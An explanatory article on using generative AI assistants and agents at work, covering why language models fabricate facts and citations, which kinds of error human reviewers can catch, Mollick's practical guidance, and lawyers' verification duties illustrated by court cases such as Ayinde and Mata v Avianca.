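# Using generative AI as an assistant at work, and how far people can check its output

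## What does it mean to check the work of an AI assistant?

A generative AI assistant is a system that uses a large language model to produce text, code, analysis or images on request. Lawyers, accountants, doctors, programmers and office workers now use such assistants for ordinary parts of their jobs. Employers and professional bodies mostly advise them to use the assistant, check what it produces, and take responsibility for the result, but the checking gets the least explanation. It can mean anything from skimming the output to researching the question again, and these find very different mistakes.

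Suppose a consultant's client makes heat pumps and is thinking of selling them in a new country. She asks an AI assistant for a market report and soon has 20 pages with 60 figures (market size, growth rates, prices, competitors' shares) and 15 citations. The report is well organised and reads like the work of a competent colleague. She has to decide whether to send it to the client under her own name.

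### How the text comes about

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, thousands of times for a 20-page document. Developers first train the model by having it predict the next word across an enormous amount of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that none of this writing is labeled "true" or "false". The model is given examples of fluent language and has to approximate them.

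A model learns spelling, grammar and the layout of a business report well because they follow patterns that recur constantly, whereas a person's birthday follows no pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice that at which it would misclassify statements in a set that is half valid and half random errors. Facts that appear only once in the training data are prone to such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, then in the paper's simplified setting a model fresh from this first stage of training should make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives, even when the data contain no mistakes. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear so often in the data.

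That result covers only the first stage of training. Later training and web search both reduce errors, and OpenAI reports that its newer models make fewer errors but still make some. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to the way developers score their models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

A citation has a regular form (surnames, year, title, publisher) that a language model learns easily, but whether a particular publication exists is a one-off fact. An invented citation can therefore look exactly as good to the consultant as a real one, and so can an invented growth rate of 7.4% a year. A plausible statement, quotation or source that the AI has made up is usually called a hallucination, or more plainly a fabrication. In a human colleague's work, tidy prose and neat footnotes are at least weak evidence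 of care, because someone who took trouble over the wording probably took trouble over the numbers too, but that inference fails with a language model.

So far the assistant has been a chatbot, which supplies text and leaves everything else to the consultant. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, files or email. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting such systems, attributes the difference to this direct access to tools, which lets an agent take actions that a chatbot could only describe. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives an example from finance, where a language model can provide information on investment strategies, while an agent can execute the trades.

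An agent with the heat-pump job might search for statistics, download a spreadsheet, drop the rows it cannot parse, compute growth rates, lay out the document and email it to the client. This makes checking harder because the agent can make a mistake in a step that leaves no trace in the 20 pages, such as dropping rows, and because some steps, such as sending the email, take effect before anyone has read the document.

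The meaning of "agent" varies. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies the term to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, requires an agent to keep a persistent state across interactions, make multi-step plans, use outside tools, and be free to act without a person's approval at each step. The label "agent" is therefore a poor guide to how much a product does without supervision.

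### Errors, sorted by how a person can find them

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes between bounded and unbounded checks in university mathematics, and the distinction also applies well to office work. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort and without reconstructing it. For example, a student can put a claimed solution back into the equation and see whether the two sides agree. Deciding whether a growth process is exponential or will level off is an unbounded check, because there is no equation to go back to. Osano holds that an unbounded check takes essentially the competence needed to do the work, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

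Suppose the heat-pump report contains five errors.

- **A fabricated source.** Citation 9 names a survey by a trade association that never ran one. A trainee can search the association's website in a few minutes. Proving that an obscure document does not exist is harder, but the consultant needs no proof, since failing to find it is reason enough to strike it out.
- **A wrong figure.** The market size on page 3 is €420 million, and the table it cites has €240 million. Finding this takes opening the table and knowing which row to read. Some wrong figures need no source at all, such as market shares that add up to 115%. Others survive a look at the source: the number matches, but the table counts units sold and the sentence is about units installed.
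- **A faulty inference.** Sales grew by 20% a year for three years, and the projection carries that rate forward to 2030. The historical numbers are right. But a government subsidy was driving sales in those years, and no lookup of the growth rate will bring that out. The reader has to ask what caused the growth, and has to know enough to ask.
- **A missing consideration.** The subsidy ends next year, and the 20 pages contain nothing about it. There is no sentence to test. Someone notices the gap only by bringing the subject to the page.
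- **A poor judgement.** The recommendation is to buy a local installation firm instead of selling through distributors. Every fact behind it may be correct and it may still be bad advice for this client, with its debts and its impatient board. To judge the advice the consultant needs about what she would have needed to give it.

This order is rough. Osano was writing about mathematics, and an experienced reader sometimes sees at a glance that a recommendation is absurd, while a single figure behind a paywall can take an afternoon to check. The general direction still seems right, because outside evidence can settle whether a source is fabricated but mostly can't settle whether a judgement is poor.

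Before checking AI text, a reader must also work out what kind of statement each passage is. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) contrasts this with reading a thermometer, where the reader knows in advance that the reading is a temperature. Each kind of statement has its own standard: truth for facts, correctness for calculations, plausibility for inferences, and justification for opinions. For example, "At 20% a year sales will triple by 2030, which makes early entry attractive" contains a measured rate, a calculation (correct, over six years), a forecast and an opinion, so confirming the arithmetic checks only one of its four parts.

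Testing a few parts of a document and inferring the quality of the rest works much less well with an AI assistant than with a junior analyst. It works tolerably well with the analyst because a person who handled the difficult forecast properly can probably copy a number from one page to another. An AI assistant is less predictable because of the "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but at which it fails. The name comes from an experiment with management consultants. Mollick (2026), in *Co-Existence*, places winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad inside the frontier, and reliably counting the objects in a picture and staying consistent through a long conversation outside it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment backed by more than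 30 countries and international organisations, also describes both gold-medal mathematics and failures at some seemingly simple tasks. In the heat-pump report, a respectable statistical forecast on page 12 might appear a few pages from a market size that contradicts the one on page 3. The boundary also moves as models improve, so last year's experience of where the mistakes fall may mislead.

### Reading, verifying, redoing and approving

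Guidance often uses "check" or "review" for four activities that have little in common.

Most people start by reading for plausibility. The consultant reads the 20 pages and looks for anything that seems wrong. She relies only on what she already knows, so she will notice a market size larger than the country's whole economy but miss a well-formed citation to a survey that never took place.

Verification means testing output against something independent of the AI that produced it. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, gives as examples cross-referencing external sources, consulting experts in the field and checking cited references. It also includes cross-checking with AI tools, but that check still has to be independent. Asking the assistant whether it is sure of citation 9 is therefore not verification.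 Asking a second assistant is better if it retrieves the actual document for the consultant to read. Its agreement alone is worth less, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other, as Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out about AI-produced research in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*.

Eigner and colleagues also explain what a successful check establishes by separating the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what is actually checked) and the verdict, which applies only to the artefact. Suppose the claim is that installations doubled between 2021 and 2024, with a ministry bulletin as its source. The consultant searches for the bulletin, finds it and ticks off the citation. This establishes that the bulletin exists, but the tick mark hides the fact that nobody has checked whether it supports the claim.

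The consultant can make the assistant's output easier to check by choosing its sources in advance. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes university study materials that a model generates from the course's own documents, so the expert checking them only has to compare the text with a known set of sources. The consultant could do the same with a dozen documents she trusts. This makes fabrications rarer and easier to spot but does not eliminate them, and checking still takes work and subject expertise. Comparing the output with the dozen documents also will not reveal a subject that all of them leave out.

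Redoing the work means producing the result again independently. The consultant picks her own data, estimates the market size before looking at the assistant's number, and compares the two. This catches errors that verification misses, partly because anyone who builds a forecast has to think about what drives sales. But it can use up all the time the assistant saved.

Approving is the decision to let the output take effect. It is an exercise of authority, and on its own it finds no errors at all. The other three activities differ in what they can find, even for someone who does them carefully:

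| Error | Reading for plausibility | Verifying against a source | Redoing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Rarely | Yes | Only if the new route needs that source |
| Wrong figure | If it is absurd | Yes, where a good source exists | Yes |
| Faulty inference | If the reader knows the market | Confirms the premises, not the step between them | Usually |
| Missing consideration | If the reader already has it in mind | No, there is nothing to look up | Sometimes |
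| Poor judgement | If the reader could have given the advice | No | Yields a second opinion to set beside the first |

### The person who answers for it

Having a human in the loop is different from having human oversight, though people often use the two phrases interchangeably. A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve AI output before it takes effect. If the consultant's firm requires a partner to release every report, there is a human in the loop, whether or not the partner reads the report. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what the AI system does. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* (the text as at 27 July 2026), part of the European Union's AI Act, the people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt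 the system. The Act would not normally class an assistant drafting a market report as high-risk, but the list works as a definition of oversight for any system. A partner who releases the heat-pump report without knowing the market is in the loop but has very little oversight.

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. If the report contains ten errors and the consultant finds six, her rate is 60%. She cannot work this out herself, because she doesn't know how many errors she missed. In Naito's notation, if an organisation produces *V* outputs, each contains an error with probability *p*, and a reviewer detects each error with probability *d*, then reviewers find *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). Suppose a firm produces 200 reports a year, 30% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Reviewers find 36 errors, which may look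 like proof that review is working, but another 24 reach clients.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. The consultant shows it when she sees a market size of €420 million on page 3 and moves on without looking it up herself, as she had meant to. Overreliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong, and she has done this too, since the true figure is €240 million. If the figure had been right, her automation bias would have been the same, but nobody would have noticed it. An error of omission is a failure to notice something important that the AI left out or did not flag. The assistant's failure to mention the end of the subsidy is a fault in the document, and the consultant makes an error of omission when she reads to the end without noticing the gap. Researchers have long studied why capable people do these things,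 and most of that research is older than language models.

Naito observes that both oversight rules and workplace guidelines assume that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve. When the consultant signs the 20 pages, she becomes answerable for the 60 figures, the 15 citations, the reasoning that connects them, anything left out, and the final advice. She can look up the citations this afternoon. Because guidance makes a person answerable for the whole output, it matters how much of it that person can check.

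## What do the practical guides advise?

Probably the best-known guide for people in the consultant's position is *Co-Intelligence* (2024), by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how AI affects work. It gives four rules for using an AI assistant. Mollick wrote them for chatbots, and he revised much of the advice in 2026, once agents could do hours of work alone.

### Four rules for a chatbot

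The first rule is to always invite AI to the table. In a podcast by Stanford Seed (2024), Mollick said this is because nobody knows what AI is good or bad at in a particular job. He said OpenAI has no secret manual, and its staff have never thought about how a small business owner in Sierra Leone might use their product. People have to find out for themselves by using AI "a lot for everything you possibly can". As a loose rule of thumb, he suggested about ten hours of practice, because many people give up after bad early answers.

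A consultant can try the assistant on her ordinary jobs, such as summarising interview notes, listing competitors or criticising a draft. She will learn most from jobs whose answers she already has. If she asks for a report on a market that she researched by hand last year, she can compare it with her own work and look for wrong market sizes, invented sources or missing subsidies. If the market is unfamiliar, she will have little idea how good the report is. Mollick calls for "disciplined experimentation", and the discipline probably consists mostly of making comparisons like this.

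The next rule is "Be the human in the loop". On the podcast, Mollick explained it in terms of dividing work between people and AI, although the wording suggests reviewing output. He said that AI does better than many people at parts of their jobs, though not at the whole job, and that whatever a person does best, she almost certainly does better than the AI. She should therefore work out what that is, get better at it, and hand over other parts. The consultant might keep the client meetings and the final recommendation, and give the AI the layout and the first description of the market.

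She can use that to decide what to hand over to the AI, but not to find the wrong market size in its output. The premise also holds less well now. Mollick (2026), in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, wrote that AI now outperforms people in some important areas of work. A worker who reviews only what she does better than the AI would have less and less to review.

Mollick also advises people to treat AI like a person and to tell it what kind of person it is. He told Stanford Seed that models learn from human language and respond best to it. He compared the possible answers to a cloud of points, where a vague request gets an average answer from the middle and context gets one from a part of the cloud that suits the user better. His example was telling the assistant that it is an expert marketing manager in India who focuses on technology ventures working with the United States.

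The consultant would therefore brief the assistant as she would a new colleague, explaining who the client is, what decision depends on the report, how much debt the company has and how impatient its board is. This could well improve the recommendation to buy an installation firm, but it is much less likely to help with the fabricated survey in citation 9. Calling the assistant a heat-pump expert does not give it statistics it lacked. Mollick himself is uneasy about comparing the assistant to a person, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* quotes him calling the comparison an "interesting trap".

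The last rule is to assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use. Mollick's reason is that development is still at an early stage, and he complained that startups were betting on solutions to the weaknesses of current models. In practice, this means repeating old tests whenever a new model arrives. A new model may make checking easier by inventing fewer citations, but it also makes part of what the consultant learned in her ten hours out of date.

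These rules rest mostly on experience, though Mollick cited one controlled experiment on the podcast, in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya business advice from GPT-4. By his account, the strongest entrepreneurs' profits improved by 18%, while the weakest did worse. He offered this as a reason to start using AI, and 18% is a very large effect for business advice. But it is also a reason to hesitate before using AI for every task, since GPT-4 helped some people and hurt others. The weaker entrepreneurs may have been worse at telling good advice from bad, though the result doesn't establish this.

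### What ended with the chatbot period

Mollick (2026), in *The twilight of the chatbots*, describes the older way of working, in which people asked the AI to do something, checked the result, and then asked for the next step. Checking was part of the routine, since a consultant could hardly ask for a sales projection without first seeing the market size it was based on.

Agents remove those pauses. Mollick cites a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that the model Claude Opus 4.7 could work alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and build a software package that would take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. That is a wide range from a single project, and Mollick adds that AI systems don't pass every such test. In an interview with Safian for the magazine *Fast Company*, published in Arabic as *كيف تثق بالذكاء الاصطناعي من دون الاستسلام له؟*, he said "up to" 17 weeks and left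 out the lower figure.

In the same interview he recalled that GPT-4, the best model when he wrote *Co-Intelligence*, could do about four minutes of work alone with a 50% success rate. If an agent completes half of its jobs correctly, someone still has to check them to find out which ones are right.

Mollick had already begun to change what he meant by a human in the loop. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Mollick described debating statistical methods with an agent that had built its own research environment. He concluded that the human's role was moving from fixing AI mistakes to directing AI work, but that the model still needed a manager who could guide and check it. That checking now comes after hours of work, and it competes for time with planning the next job.

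He explained his reasons more fully in a 2026 podcast interview, Sana's *Ethan Mollick*. He said that chatbots had needed close watching because they made many errors and could not act in the world, but that fabrications have since become rarer and independent judges often rate hours-long AI work as highly as that of experts. He also conceded that people don't verify as much as they should, and said they would not use a complete, reproducible record of an agent's steps even if they had one. This is surprising, given his own rule about humans in the loop, and it counts against any arrangement whose safety depends on somebody reading the record.

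According to *The twilight of the chatbots*, the best way to use agents is to think of yourself as a manager. Mollick cites a joint study by OpenAI and academic economists in which a quarter of OpenAI's workers had at least four agents running at once in a given week. Legal and HR staff had adopted agents at nearly the same rate as technical staff. OpenAI sells agents, so its workers aren't typical, but Mollick thinks other workplaces may follow. If the consultant ran four jobs like the heat-pump report at once, she would get back 80 pages with 240 figures and 60 citations.

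The advice on how to instruct the agents has changed too. In a November 2026 interview, reported in IT之家's *沃顿教授：转行技工难以抵御 AI 冲击，四类核心能力才是破局关键*, Mollick said that the old prompting tricks were gradually becoming less effective and that prompting was becoming more like project management. The user states what she wants, what would make it acceptable, how to test it and in what stages to deliver it. She can also ask for five versions to choose from.

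For the heat-pump report, the consultant could require every figure to link to the table and row it came from, and market shares to add up to 100%. She could have the agent stop after collecting the data, so that she can see which rows it dropped. She could also ask for a list of every government policy due to change before 2030. These requirements make some of the checking much easier, because she can compare a figure with a known row instead of hunting for it. But they only help with problems she has thought of, and she may not have thought of the end of the subsidy.

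### Centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers

Mollick now distinguishes three ways of working with AI. A centaur, named after the half-human, half-horse creature, divides the work clearly between the person and the AI. A cyborg works with the AI continuously and passes pieces back and forth. A conjurer delegates the whole job to an agent. Mollick told Safian that people using chatbots had to work as centaurs or cyborgs, because they had to push the AI forward one step at a time. He thinks conjuring is the only way to get the full benefit of agents.

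The older pair of names, "centaur" and "cyborg", goes back to research on management consultants. A reading list, prometheusroot's *Ethan Mollick*, traces them to a 2023 post by Mollick. That year, the experiment behind the term "jagged frontier" randomised 758 consultants' access to GPT-4. The researchers noticed the two patterns in how the consultants worked, but they didn't randomise the style of working, so the experiment can't show whether centaurs or cyborgs catch more errors. According to the review *Buckle Up* (2024), Mollick's *Co-Intelligence* used both names alongside "just me" tasks, which people should keep, and "delegated" tasks, which they can safely hand over. Conjuring is delegation on a much larger scale, and it is harder to call safe.

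In *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*, Arnold (2026) sorted her own work as an educator into the three modes, and her examples show how much the checking differs between them.

Her centaur tasks include analysing qualitative data such as interviews. She reads the data and does the first round of coding (labelling passages by theme) before the AI suggests further categories, so she can check each suggestion against interviews she already knows. In the same way, the consultant might write the forecast and the recommendation and leave the competitor table to the assistant. The consultant then knows which cells the AI produced and only has to check those against company accounts. She could still miss an omission if the assistant leaves out a competitor she has never heard of.

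When Arnold develops a research argument, she works as a cyborg, moving between data, theory and her own interpretation while the AI tests the argument and looks for gaps. She finds this mode the hardest to describe because she loses track of where her contribution ends. She wrote her article this way too, dictating her ideas and instructing the AI search tool Perplexity to draft the list of tasks. Perplexity sometimes confused Mollick's terms, and she caught the mistakes because she had read his book.

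A consultant who spends an hour revising a sales projection with an assistant does some checking as she reads and reacts to each version. But by the end she may not remember whether the 20% growth rate came from her notes or from the assistant. It would help her to trace every figure back to a source when she finishes, including those that feel like her own.

Arnold's example of conjuring is the weekly pile of circulars she receives at work. Google's NotebookLM turns them into a short audio briefing, and she decides what needs her attention. She can check anything in the briefing against the original circular, but to find out what it left out she would have to read the circulars herself, which she wanted to avoid. That limit on checking may be acceptable for circulars. The consultant who has an agent produce the whole heat-pump report accepts the same limit with more at stake, since she sees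 only the finished pages and any of the report's five errors might be in them.

Mollick's account of how he wrote *Co-Existence* (October 2026), the book that sets out the three modes, is more concrete about checking than the four rules are. He wrote every chapter draft himself, partly because readers expected his own views and partly because he considers AI a poor long-form writer. He had several AI models check his facts, but he also read every paper or citation himself. For the book's website, he gave an agent a few instructions, the text and the cover, then asked for changes. He let another agent do most of the testing of a web page aimed at AI readers.

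He seems to have put more effort into checking where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to see. An author can judge a website by looking at it, and a clumsy page does little harm, but a fabricated citation in a book about AI would embarrass him for years. This approach is sensible, but he had written about the subject for years and could judge the papers he read. It is also only one person's practice, and he doesn't report how many errors he or the models found.

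### Guides from an economist and a company

In *Generative AI for Economic Research*, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2023, University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek rated how useful language models were for dozens of tasks. The tasks covered six areas (ideation and feedback, writing, background research, data analysis, coding and mathematical derivations), and he rated each on a three-step scale. "Experimental" tasks gave inconsistent results and needed a lot of human oversight. "Useful" ones still needed oversight but would probably save time, and economists could build "highly useful" ones into their routine. He rated brainstorming "highly useful" and literature search "experimental", since the models of the time often invented references.

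The scale gives a worker some idea of how much to check, which Mollick's rules do not. But Korinek based the ratings on his own judgement from trying out the models, not on measured error rates, and they go out of date quickly. He has since updated the guide, and his 2025 paper, *AI Agents for Economic Research*, shows economists without programming experience how to build their own agents. A rating also describes a kind of task in general, so an economist who knows that summaries are usually good still has to find the one that reverses a paper's conclusion.

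AI companies also write guides, mostly about getting better output. Google's *Prompting guide 101*, for workers who use its Gemini assistant, recommends building a prompt from a persona, a task, some context and a format. It also tells workers to review the output for clarity, relevance and accuracy before they use it, and reminds them that the final output is theirs. Workers can judge clarity and relevance by reading the output, but they have to check its accuracy against the sources.

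The guides agree on much of their advice. Mollick and Korinek both want people to try AI on work from their own field, Mollick and Google both recommend giving it context, and all three expect a person to check its output. For confidential data, Arnold's practice of using only AI systems approved for business is a reasonable minimum. The consultant should decide how to handle such data before her first experiment, because trying AI on "everything you possibly can" would otherwise include her client's accounts.

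Disclosure is simple for a centaur, who can name the parts that the AI produced. Arnold expects her students to find cyborg work the hardest to describe in a transparency statement. Even an accurate statement shows only where the text came from. A client who reads "drafted with AI assistance" on the heat-pump report can't tell whether anyone opened the source table for the market size on page 3.

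### By default, or only where one can judge the result?

Mollick tells people to use AI for everything they can, but in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, he also wrote that AI is often most useful "where we're already expert enough to spot its mistakes". In *Choosing to Stay Human*, Mollick (2026) condemns "using AI as a default". He worries more that people will stop thinking and lose skills they value than that they will miss errors. Even so, his objection is hard to reconcile with his advice to use AI for everything possible.

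One way to reconcile the two is to separate trying AI out from relying on it. In the Safian interview, Mollick recommends that people use an advanced model, so that they don't underestimate what AI can do, and use it in a field they know well, so that they aren't overly impressed. People who explore an unfamiliar subject with AI may never notice the jagged frontier. He compares this to watching a television programme that seems clever until it turns to a subject the viewer knows. On this reading, the consultant may experiment with AI on any subject but should send a client only work she can judge.

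However, people often turn to AI for things they don't know. The consultant can write about her client without help, but she wants help with the new country's subsidy law, where she is least able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Some evidence favours relying on AI mainly where one has expertise. *The twilight of the chatbots* cites a study of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Software engineers succeeded at coding tasks about as often as people from other professions did. Experience in the subject of the task mattered more, and people with more of it succeeded more often and got more useful output from each prompt. Expertise was not assigned at random, so experts may also have chosen more suitable tasks or described them better. Their success also doesn't show that they catch a high share of the AI's mistakes, since an expert might succeed by asking for the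 right thing and never have a mistake to catch.

The strongest experiments behind Mollick's advice on when not to use AI come from schools. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey, those with plain ChatGPT did better homework but scored 17% lower on a later test than students who had no AI (Business Today, *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%*). In Taipei, by contrast, a five-month programming course in which an AI tutor chose each student's sequence of problems raised scores on a final exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations. Both experiments measured what students learned, so they support advice about practising without AI much more than any particular way of checking a report.

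Beginners are in the most difficult position. In the November interview, Mollick described newcomers who give a request straight to Claude and hand in the result, without the judgement to tell whether it is any good. He wants employers to treat training as a serious job, but that takes years and doesn't help with a report due on Friday. His advice to work where one has expertise implies that a beginner facing that deadline should find someone who knows the market, narrow the report to what she can support, or tell the client which parts nobody has verified. These options are not explicit in any of the four rules. Google reminds users that the output is theirs, so she is responsible for the report either way.

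## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Management consultants need no licence, so if the consultant sends out the heat-pump report unchecked, she risks an angry client and perhaps a lawsuit. If a lawyer files an unchecked court document, the court can fine her and her regulator can take away her licence. Lawyers also have the most detailed rules about checking AI output, mainly because judges keep finding invented cases in court filings.

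### What lawyers have to check

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026) contains no new duties, but a solicitor who disregards it risks disciplinary action. The SRA applies its existing code of conduct to AI, on the basis that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors stay accountable for their work however they prepare it.

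The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) asks solicitors to be sure that every case they name in court documents is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and advances the argument. A trainee can confirm in minutes that a case exists by searching for its title, but someone has to read the case and understand the dispute to confirm that it advances the argument.

The duty is weaker for omissions. The code requires solicitors to draw the court's attention to relevant cases "of which you are aware". If an AI assistant leaves out the leading case against the client and the solicitor has never heard of it, she hasn't broken that rule, though she may have broken the separate rule on competent service.

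The SRA sets the standard for checking but lets firms choose the method, asking for a "proportionate, risk-based approach". That makes sense for a regulator that covers both sole practitioners and global firms, but a solicitor may learn that her method was too weak only when it misses a false case. Supervisors answer for the work of the people they manage and must make sure those people are competent, but the SRA has no advice for a supervisor with more drafts than she can read. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and its investigations cover supervision as well as false citations.

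The Law Society, these solicitors' professional body, gives more detailed guidance in *Generative AI*, which it updated in June 2026. Solicitors must take "positive steps" to make sure that everything they submit to a court is accurate and comes from genuine sources. They should read all of it, including the court forms, and verify every citation in the final version. The Law Society also holds them responsible for the factual accuracy of witness statements and experts' reports, which is a lot to ask. A solicitor who submits an engineer's report on a collapsed wall can check its dates and references, but she can't do the engineer's calculations herself.

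In the United States, each state sets its own conduct rules for lawyers, usually based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the most influential reading of those rules for generative AI. It warns that a lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree" of independent verification may breach her duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts herself and found the summaries accurate.

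This is practical when time is short, but small tests prove less than they seem to. Suppose she reads 20 contracts and finds no errors in the summaries. At the usual 95% confidence level, she still can't rule out an error rate of nearly 14%, which would mean about 70 bad summaries in a set of 500. Even that assumes the 20 contracts resemble the others.

The ABA also allows less checking with a tool designed for legal work, particularly one that the lawyer knows from experience. This is harder to defend, because legal research systems that retrieve real documents still gave fabricated or false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those systems have changed since the tests, but a lawyer can't assume that a product is safe because it comes from a legal publisher. The National Law Review's *American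 Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) describes recent advice from both bodies as "incomplete, imprecise, or incorrect".

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) is stricter and much more specific. Alabama lawyers should verify every AI-generated citation in an authoritative database such as Westlaw or Lexis, compare factual summaries with the original documents, and have a second lawyer or senior paralegal review AI-assisted briefs. They should also record which tool they used, what they asked it to do, what it produced and how they verified the output. The reviewer must use independent judgement instead of only confirming that the draft "looks right".

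The Alabama State Bar warns that non-lawyer staff may not have the training to spot invented cases or misstatements of law, and says a lawyer should review their work. That helps if the lawyer knows the area. Its main provision on time concerns billing. A lawyer who gets a brief from AI in ten minutes can't charge the client for the four hours she would have needed to write it herself. She can bill for the time she spends reviewing and correcting the draft, so the checking is paid for, at least where the client agrees to pay.

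Newer American documents devote more space to AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include one guideline on verification and another on AI agents. California has replaced its 2023 advice, and the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would address AI in the conduct rules themselves. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that the amendments would create new grounds for sanctioning lawyers. Keckley's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* (2026) reports that a New York City Bar committee wants conduct rules to address AI nationwide.

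### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

On 6 June 2025 the High Court in London gave one judgment on two unrelated cases, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Lawyers in both had relied on cases that did not exist.

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and wanted the court to review Haringey council's failure to give him temporary housing. A barrister new to the profession drafted his claim. She cited five cases that nobody could find and misstated the housing statute. When the council's lawyers could not find the cases, they asked for copies. Ayinde's solicitors, a law centre, replied that the errors were easy to explain but did not explain them. At an earlier hearing, a judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. He thought the argument was good and did not need the invented cases.

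Hamad Al-Haroun's side relied on 45 cases in his £89.4 million claim against a bank, but 18 of them did not exist. Many of the real ones did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the argument. Al-Haroun had done the legal research himself, using AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor had passed it on without checking it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for accurate legal research.

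Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, held that lawyers who research with AI have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so the solicitor could not blame his client. She said that courts can respond to failures with measures ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The Solicitors Regulation Authority notes that the court expects it will usually be right to refer a lawyer to the regulator for putting false citations before a judge.

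The court referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators. The barrister denied using AI to draft the claim. The court concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and lied about it, and that her conduct met the threshold for contempt, which can lead to prison. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of unanswered questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. The conduct of the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* did not meet the threshold, because he had not known that the citations were false.

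The court reviewed the existing guidance for lawyers and concluded that it was not enough on its own. Lee notes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that the court called for leadership, training and regulation as well as individual responsibility. The court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

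The council's lawyers had a reason to look up every case cited in Ayinde's claim, because any citation that proved false would help them win. The consultant's heat-pump report has no opposing side with a reason to check it. If citation 9 is fabricated and she misses it, the client may never try to find the survey it cites.

### Other failures, and how many there are

In the first well-known case, *Mata v Avianca* (New York, 2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the High Court in London repeated its warnings about unchecked AI errors. The National Law Review's *Alabama's New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026) reports an Alabama example, *Ibach v Stewart* (2026), in which the state's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal and imposed more than $17,000 in sanctions.

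Even the bodies that require verification make mistakes about these cases. The Law Society names the council in *Ayinde* as Hackney, but it was Haringey. The Alabama State Bar says *Mata* involved more than a dozen invented cases, but the judge had identified six. Nothing suggests that AI wrote either passage, and neither mistake does much harm. But several careful people presumably read both documents before publication, and an error like the wrong London borough is easy to miss because it looks plausible.

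Some lawyers have kept making errors with AI even after someone caught the first ones. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. An article from the legal directory Chambers says a court criticised Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, for AI-fabricated references and then for an explanatory letter, also prepared with AI, that was still wrong.

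AI errors have also appeared in judges' orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge whose law clerk had used a generative AI tool on a restraining order. The order cited a non-existent appeal decision, quoted invented extracts from the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the appeal court took him off the case.

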